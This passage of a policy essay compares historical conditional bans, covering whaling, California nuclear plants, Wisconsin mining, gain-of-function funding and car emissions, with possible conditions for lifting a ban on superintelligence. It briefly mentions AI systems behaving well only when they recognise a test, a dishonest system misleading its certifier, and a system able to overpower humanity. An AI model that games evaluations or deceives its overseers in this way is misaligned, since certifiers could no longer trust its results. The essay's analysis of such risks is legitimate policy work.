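The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) recalled the earlier position and condemned the births, but also called for a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. Its criteria included oversight and medical need, but replaced the demand for societal consensus with a weaker one, for attention to societal effects. Perhaps the organisers had decided that nobody could ever establish such a consensus. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence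 should expect similar pressure to drop their second condition, since it is the harder one to measure.

A third summit in March 2023 concluded that heritable editing remained unacceptable because researchers had not met the necessary safety standards and governments had not set up adequate oversight. In May 2025, three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium.

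### Commercial whaling

In 1982, the International Whaling Commission, an organisation of governments, agreed to a moratorium on commercial whaling by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. Its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The Commission promised to keep this decision under review on "the best scientific advice", and to assess its effects and consider other catch limits by 1990 at the latest.

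That wording required governments to consider lifting the ban, but not to lift it. The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives two of the reasons for the decision. Information on whale numbers was too uncertain for the catch rules then in use, and governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Scientists could help with only the first of these problems.

The International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee advised, and the member governments decided. Changing the catch limits requires three quarters of the votes cast for or against, and the moratorium passed with 78%. Lifting it requires the same majority, so just over a quarter of the voting members can keep the ban in place whatever the scientists advise.

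The scientists did what the Commission had asked, though later than planned. They developed a procedure that calculates a safe catch from surveys and past catches, and allows none from a stock that has probably fallen below 54% of its original size. They tested rival versions in 100-year simulations of whale populations, and deliberately gave them wrong data, such as counts that were too high. A version passed only if it still protected the whales. Certifiers of AI systems could similarly test whether a safety method still works when its main assumptions are wrong.

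At the Commission's 1992 meeting in Glasgow, 16 countries voted for a framework for setting quotas and 11 abstained (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Only Norway, which wanted to resume whaling at once, voted against. But in 1993 the Commission did not adopt the finished procedure that its scientific committee had unanimously recommended. The committee's chair, the British biologist Philip Hammond, resigned in protest, asking what purpose the committee served if governments treated such advice with contempt.

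The International Whaling Commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but kept the ban. *Resolution 1994-5* and later decisions also made whaling depend on a wider management scheme. The Commission's *Annual Report 1999* lists an inspection and observer system among the unfinished work. Talks on the scheme broke down in 2006, and the catch limits remain zero.

Whalers could fairly complain that the Commission had added a condition after its scientists had met the original one. But the Commission had good reason to demand inspectors, because it emerged in the 1990s that Soviet fleets had killed about 180,000 more whales than they had reported. Inspectors would provide evidence that whalers will in fact hunt sustainably, which the procedure had only shown to be possible. The Statement's wording likewise requires evidence about developers' conduct as well as their methods.

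Some governments would probably have opposed whaling even with perfect inspections. Their votes looked the same as those of governments worried about cheating, so nobody could tell how much more evidence would have been enough. This uncertainty could also discourage AI developers, as the economic models of a very high bar predict.

Keeping the moratorium led some countries to hunt whales outside it. Norway, which was not legally bound because it had formally objected, resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland followed in 2006, and Japan left the Commission in 2019 to do the same. A few countries whaling outside the moratorium do limited damage, but a single country that left a ban on superintelligence could endanger everyone.

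### Nuclear power in California

In 1976, California banned new nuclear power plants until there was a way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. Under the California Legislature's *Section 25524.2*, the ban can end only after the state's Energy Commission finds that a demonstrated disposal technology exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The law exempted the reactors at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre.

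The Energy Commission decides whether the condition has been met, but it must report its reasons to the Legislature, and either house can reject its finding within 100 legislative days. A body that decides whether alignment research has progressed enough could share power with a legislature in the same way. In 1978, the Energy Commission reported that the condition had not been met, and it reaffirmed this in 2005.

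Neither the state nor its utilities could meet the condition alone, because disposal of high-level waste is a federal responsibility. Until 2014, utilities across the country paid the federal government a fee of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour to fund disposal. The government spent billions of dollars studying Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which Congress had chosen in 1987 as the only candidate site, but abandoned the project around 2010 after years of opposition from that state. The fee, which was similar to levies proposed for alignment research, raised plenty of money but did not produce a repository.

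Finland has built a deep repository for spent fuel, which suggests that the obstacle to building one in the United States is at least as much political as technical. But California's law requires American approval, so success abroad is not enough. If a ban on superintelligence required approval from a particular national body, it could remain in force after researchers elsewhere had solved the problem.

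The condition has kept California's ban in force for 50 years. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, accepting that the state could act for economic reasons although only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. Pressure to repeal it has grown recently. The Independent Institute's *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026) argues that the ban must be repealed, and the American Nuclear Society's *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* describes an attempt to exempt advanced reactors. But AB 2647, a bill to loosen the ban, failed in spring 2026, according to Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*.

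Even repealing California's ban on new nuclear plants might not lead to any being built. In Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026), Ralph Cavanagh, a veteran environmental negotiator, says that no utility in the state has shown the slightest interest in building one, given the cost. The length of the ban is therefore weak evidence of how much construction it has prevented. By contrast, several companies want to build superintelligence as soon as they can.

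### Mining in Wisconsin

Wisconsin tried to make its condition more concrete. Mining sulfide ore for metals can produce acid that pollutes rivers and groundwater, sometimes long after the mine closes. The Wisconsin Legislature's *1997 Wisconsin Act 171*, enacted on 22 April 1998, became known as the "prove it first" law. A company applying for a mining permit had to show that a comparable mine in the United States or Canada had operated for at least ten years without polluting water, and that one had been closed for at least ten years without polluting water. Any official finding of a violation counted as pollution, even if the mine's operator had settled without admitting fault.

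The state's Department of Natural Resources (DNR) checked the evidence, and an administrative law judge would make the final decision. The Wisconsin DNR's *1997 Act 171* describes disputes that soon arose over the wording. Citizens' groups thought a single mine should have to pass both tests, but the department decided that an applicant could use two mines. The groups also wanted the example to come from an environment like Wisconsin's. The department refused to add that requirement because legislators had repeatedly rejected it when they debated the bill.

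Only one application really tested the law. In January 1999, the Nicolet Minerals Company, which wanted to open a mine near Crandon, submitted three mines as examples. It intended a gold mine in California to pass the operating test, a gold mine in northern Canada to pass the closure test, and the Sacaton copper mine in Arizona to pass both. Officials visited all three. In May 2002, they rejected Sacaton for the time being because there was "simply not enough information" on its condition after closure, though they had no reason to believe it had polluted anything. Two Native American tribes bought the Crandon site in 2003, according to the Wisconsin DNR's *Recent and Potential Metallic Mining Projects in Wisconsin*, and the application ended without a final ruling.

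The Sacaton decision is a warning for AI developers, because nobody can later collect evidence that the operator failed to record. A developer that wants to cite ten years of good behaviour in 2040 would have to start keeping suitable records by 2030, probably before it knew what the certifier would ask for.

The condition was also too strict about new technology, since a mine that opened in 1998 with better methods and ran for ten years could not have passed the closure test until 2018. It was too lenient in requiring examples rather than a success rate. If only four of 200 closed mines had stayed clean, an applicant could have submitted one of the four and ignored the other 196. A condition for lifting a ban on superintelligence would have the same flaw if it accepted one model's clean record, so a certifier should ask about every comparable model.

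Legislators eventually removed the condition, which no one had met. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Gov. Walker Signs Bill Lifting Mining Moratorium* (2017) reported that Governor Scott Walker signed the repeal on 11 December 2017. He had voted for the moratorium in 1998, but now argued that technology had improved and mining would create jobs. The repeal took effect on 1 July 2018, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Council's *2017 Wisconsin Act 134*. A mine's technology must now be "capable of resulting in compliance" with environmental law and reasonably certain to achieve it. The Wisconsin Legislature lets applicants use predictions to show this.

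The original law passed by 29 votes to 3 in the state Senate and 91 to 6 in the Assembly, according to the Sierra Club's *History and background*. The repeal passed by 19 to 14 in the Senate and 53 to 38 in the Assembly, according to InfoSuperior's *Wisconsin Sulfide Mining Ban Eliminated*. So 58% of voting legislators were able to remove a condition that 93% had voted for two decades earlier. Sponsors who want a ban's condition to last may need to require more than a simple majority for repeal.

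Mining did not return quickly. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Mining Project in National Forest in Wisconsin Could Get Fast-Tracked Federal Permit* (2026) reported in July that nobody had mined copper or gold from sulfide ore in the state since 1997. Schultz's *The Bend Deposit and mining prospects for northern Wisconsin* (2026) reported that a director of the company exploring the most advanced site told a town meeting in February 2026 that the company was years away from applying to open a mine.

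### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research changes an organism's abilities, and the most controversial kind makes viruses more dangerous or more contagious. Supporters hope it will help prepare for natural pandemics, while critics fear that an accident could start one. Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on ‘gain-of-function’ studies* recounts safety lapses at federal laboratories. After these lapses, the US government paused funding for some of this work on 17 October 2014. The pause covered research that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air.

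The pause was to last until the government had reviewed the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy. Like the condition in the Sanders-Casar bill for pausing advanced AI, this required officials to finish a process but did not specify what they must find. The government judged for itself when it had finished.

Officials commissioned a long risk-benefit assessment from a consulting firm and took advice from an expert board. The assessment was useful but depended heavily on models, because there was little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. On 19 December 2017, the health department adopted a framework for reviewing proposals before funding them, and the NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause the same day. Many experts welcomed the framework, but some thought it left important questions open,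 according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*.

The pause ended after three years because officials had decided that they could judge projects one at a time. Nobody had shown that the research was safe. The change was reasonable, but we can't infer how dangerous the viruses were from the condition being called "met".

The permission did not last either. In May 2025, after the COVID-19 pandemic and a long dispute over its origin, a presidential order directed officials to stop dangerous work of this kind. On 20 July 2026, the White House approved a new policy to replace rules from 2024, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In the NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's head called the policy the first explicit prohibition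 on dangerous gain-of-function research.

The prohibition applies to federal funding. Projects that might fall under it can still get money after a risk-benefit analysis and a review by an independent, government-wide body, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Governments can thus reimpose a ban after lifting it, but only if they still control the activity.

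### Car emissions

Governments can also demand a technology that does not exist yet without banning the product in the meantime. The US Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 required new cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by the 1975 model year, and about 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. No manufacturer could do this at the time, and any that missed a deadline would lose the right to sell new cars.

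The Environmental Protection Agency judged compliance by measuring grams of pollution per mile. It could grant a one-year extension if the technology was not available. Manufacturers asked for one, and the agency refused in 1972. A court told it to reconsider, partly because closing the car industry would have been so costly. In April 1973, the agency granted the extension and set interim limits strict enough that manufacturers fitted catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, to most American cars of the 1975 model year.

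Competition also helped. Honda showed in 1972 that a new engine could meet the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter, which made it harder for larger companies to claim that this was impossible. Congress still postponed the deadlines twice and loosened the target for nitrogen oxides. New cars met the original limit for unburnt fuel in the 1980 model year and the one for carbon monoxide in 1981, about five and six years late.

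Car manufacturers had a much stronger incentive than AI developers would have under a ban. They risked losing existing sales, whereas an AI company that does no alignment research would only fail to gain a new product. On the other hand, the government could not credibly threaten to shut down the car industry, but it could easily keep a ban on something nobody was selling yet.

Regulators could use the same method for AI systems that companies already sell. They could require developers to detect 90% of planted faults by 2030, for example, or stop selling their newest models. This would create demand for better audits without allowing anyone to build a superintelligence. But the EPA could measure exhaust directly, and a car could not behave well merely because it recognised the test. (Volkswagen later programmed its diesel cars to do just that, and regulators took years to notice.)

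### How the cases compare

| Case | Condition | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Hazards better evaluated, or spread prevented | Scientists, then NIH | Bar met |
| Heritable gene editing, 2015 | Safety resolved and broad societal consensus | Nobody named | Bar never met; ban broken in 2018 |
| Commercial whaling, 1982 | Scientific assessment, then a review of catch limits | Member governments | Scientific bar met, but ban kept |
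| Nuclear plants in California, 1976 | Demonstrated and approved waste disposal | Energy Commission, subject to the Legislature | Bar never met; ban still in force |
| Sulfide mining in Wisconsin, 1998 | Examples of mines without pollution | State officials and a judge | Bar never met; law repealed in 2017 |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Completed review and new policy | US government | Bar met in 2017; new prohibition in 2026 |
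| Car emissions, 1970 (not a ban) | Cuts of about 90% | EPA | Bar mostly met, five to six years late |

These cases are too few and too different to give a success rate. Only two of the bans ended because someone met the condition, and both conditions were fairly easy to meet. Scientists could resume work on recombinant DNA once they had adequate containment, and officials could resume funding virus research once they had written a policy. Neither condition required anyone to show that the research itself was harmless.

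### What transfers to superintelligence

The strongest lesson from these bans is that a condition for lifting a ban on superintelligence should depend as far as possible on results alignment researchers can produce, so that they have a reason to work towards it. Molecular biologists could design safer bacteria themselves, and car manufacturers could build cleaner engines. But California's utilities had to wait for the federal government, and whalers had to persuade governments that might never have agreed.

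Biologists could apply a condition as vague as "better evaluated" because they trusted one another and agreed on who should decide. AI developers, their critics and rival governments trust each other much less, so they would need a more exact condition and a named certifier. Wisconsin's experience shows that even an exact condition will not prevent arguments about which evidence counts.

A condition may not keep politics out of the decision to lift a ban. Wisconsin repealed its condition, and the Whaling Commission kept its ban after its scientists had finished their work. A law could require more than one vote to overrule the certifier, whether to lift the ban or to keep it. This would not fully bind a future legislature, but it would make any departure from the certifier's decision visible.

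The histories are much less useful as evidence that people could safely try superintelligence once a condition was met. In most of them, people could run small trials: biologists could test one weakened strain in a sealed laboratory, a whaling commission could allow a small catch from one stock, and a mining regulator could watch a single mine. Researchers can run comparable trials with weak AI systems, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, those trials provide little evidence about a system strong enough to overpower humanity.

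Most errors could also be corrected. If a whale catch was too high, the next survey would show a smaller population, and the procedure would reduce the limit. If NIH had relaxed its guidelines too early, it could have tightened them after the first infections. Some damage would have been permanent, including genetic changes passed on by edited children or groundwater polluted for centuries. But people would have remained in control and able to prevent further damage, which nobody can count on after a failure with superintelligence.

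Earlier researchers also studied things that did not try to deceive them. Bacteria and whales do not change their behavior to influence a decision about a ban or quota. The whaling procedure still had to allow for dishonest people, and a certifier of superintelligence would also have to allow for a dishonest system.

Gain-of-function research is the closest parallel because a virus escaping from even a small experiment could cause a global disaster. The US government never found a direct way to test how likely that was, and it revised its policy several times as presidents and public opinion changed. If governments treated superintelligence the same way, they might lift the ban without new evidence of safety and then be unable to restore it.
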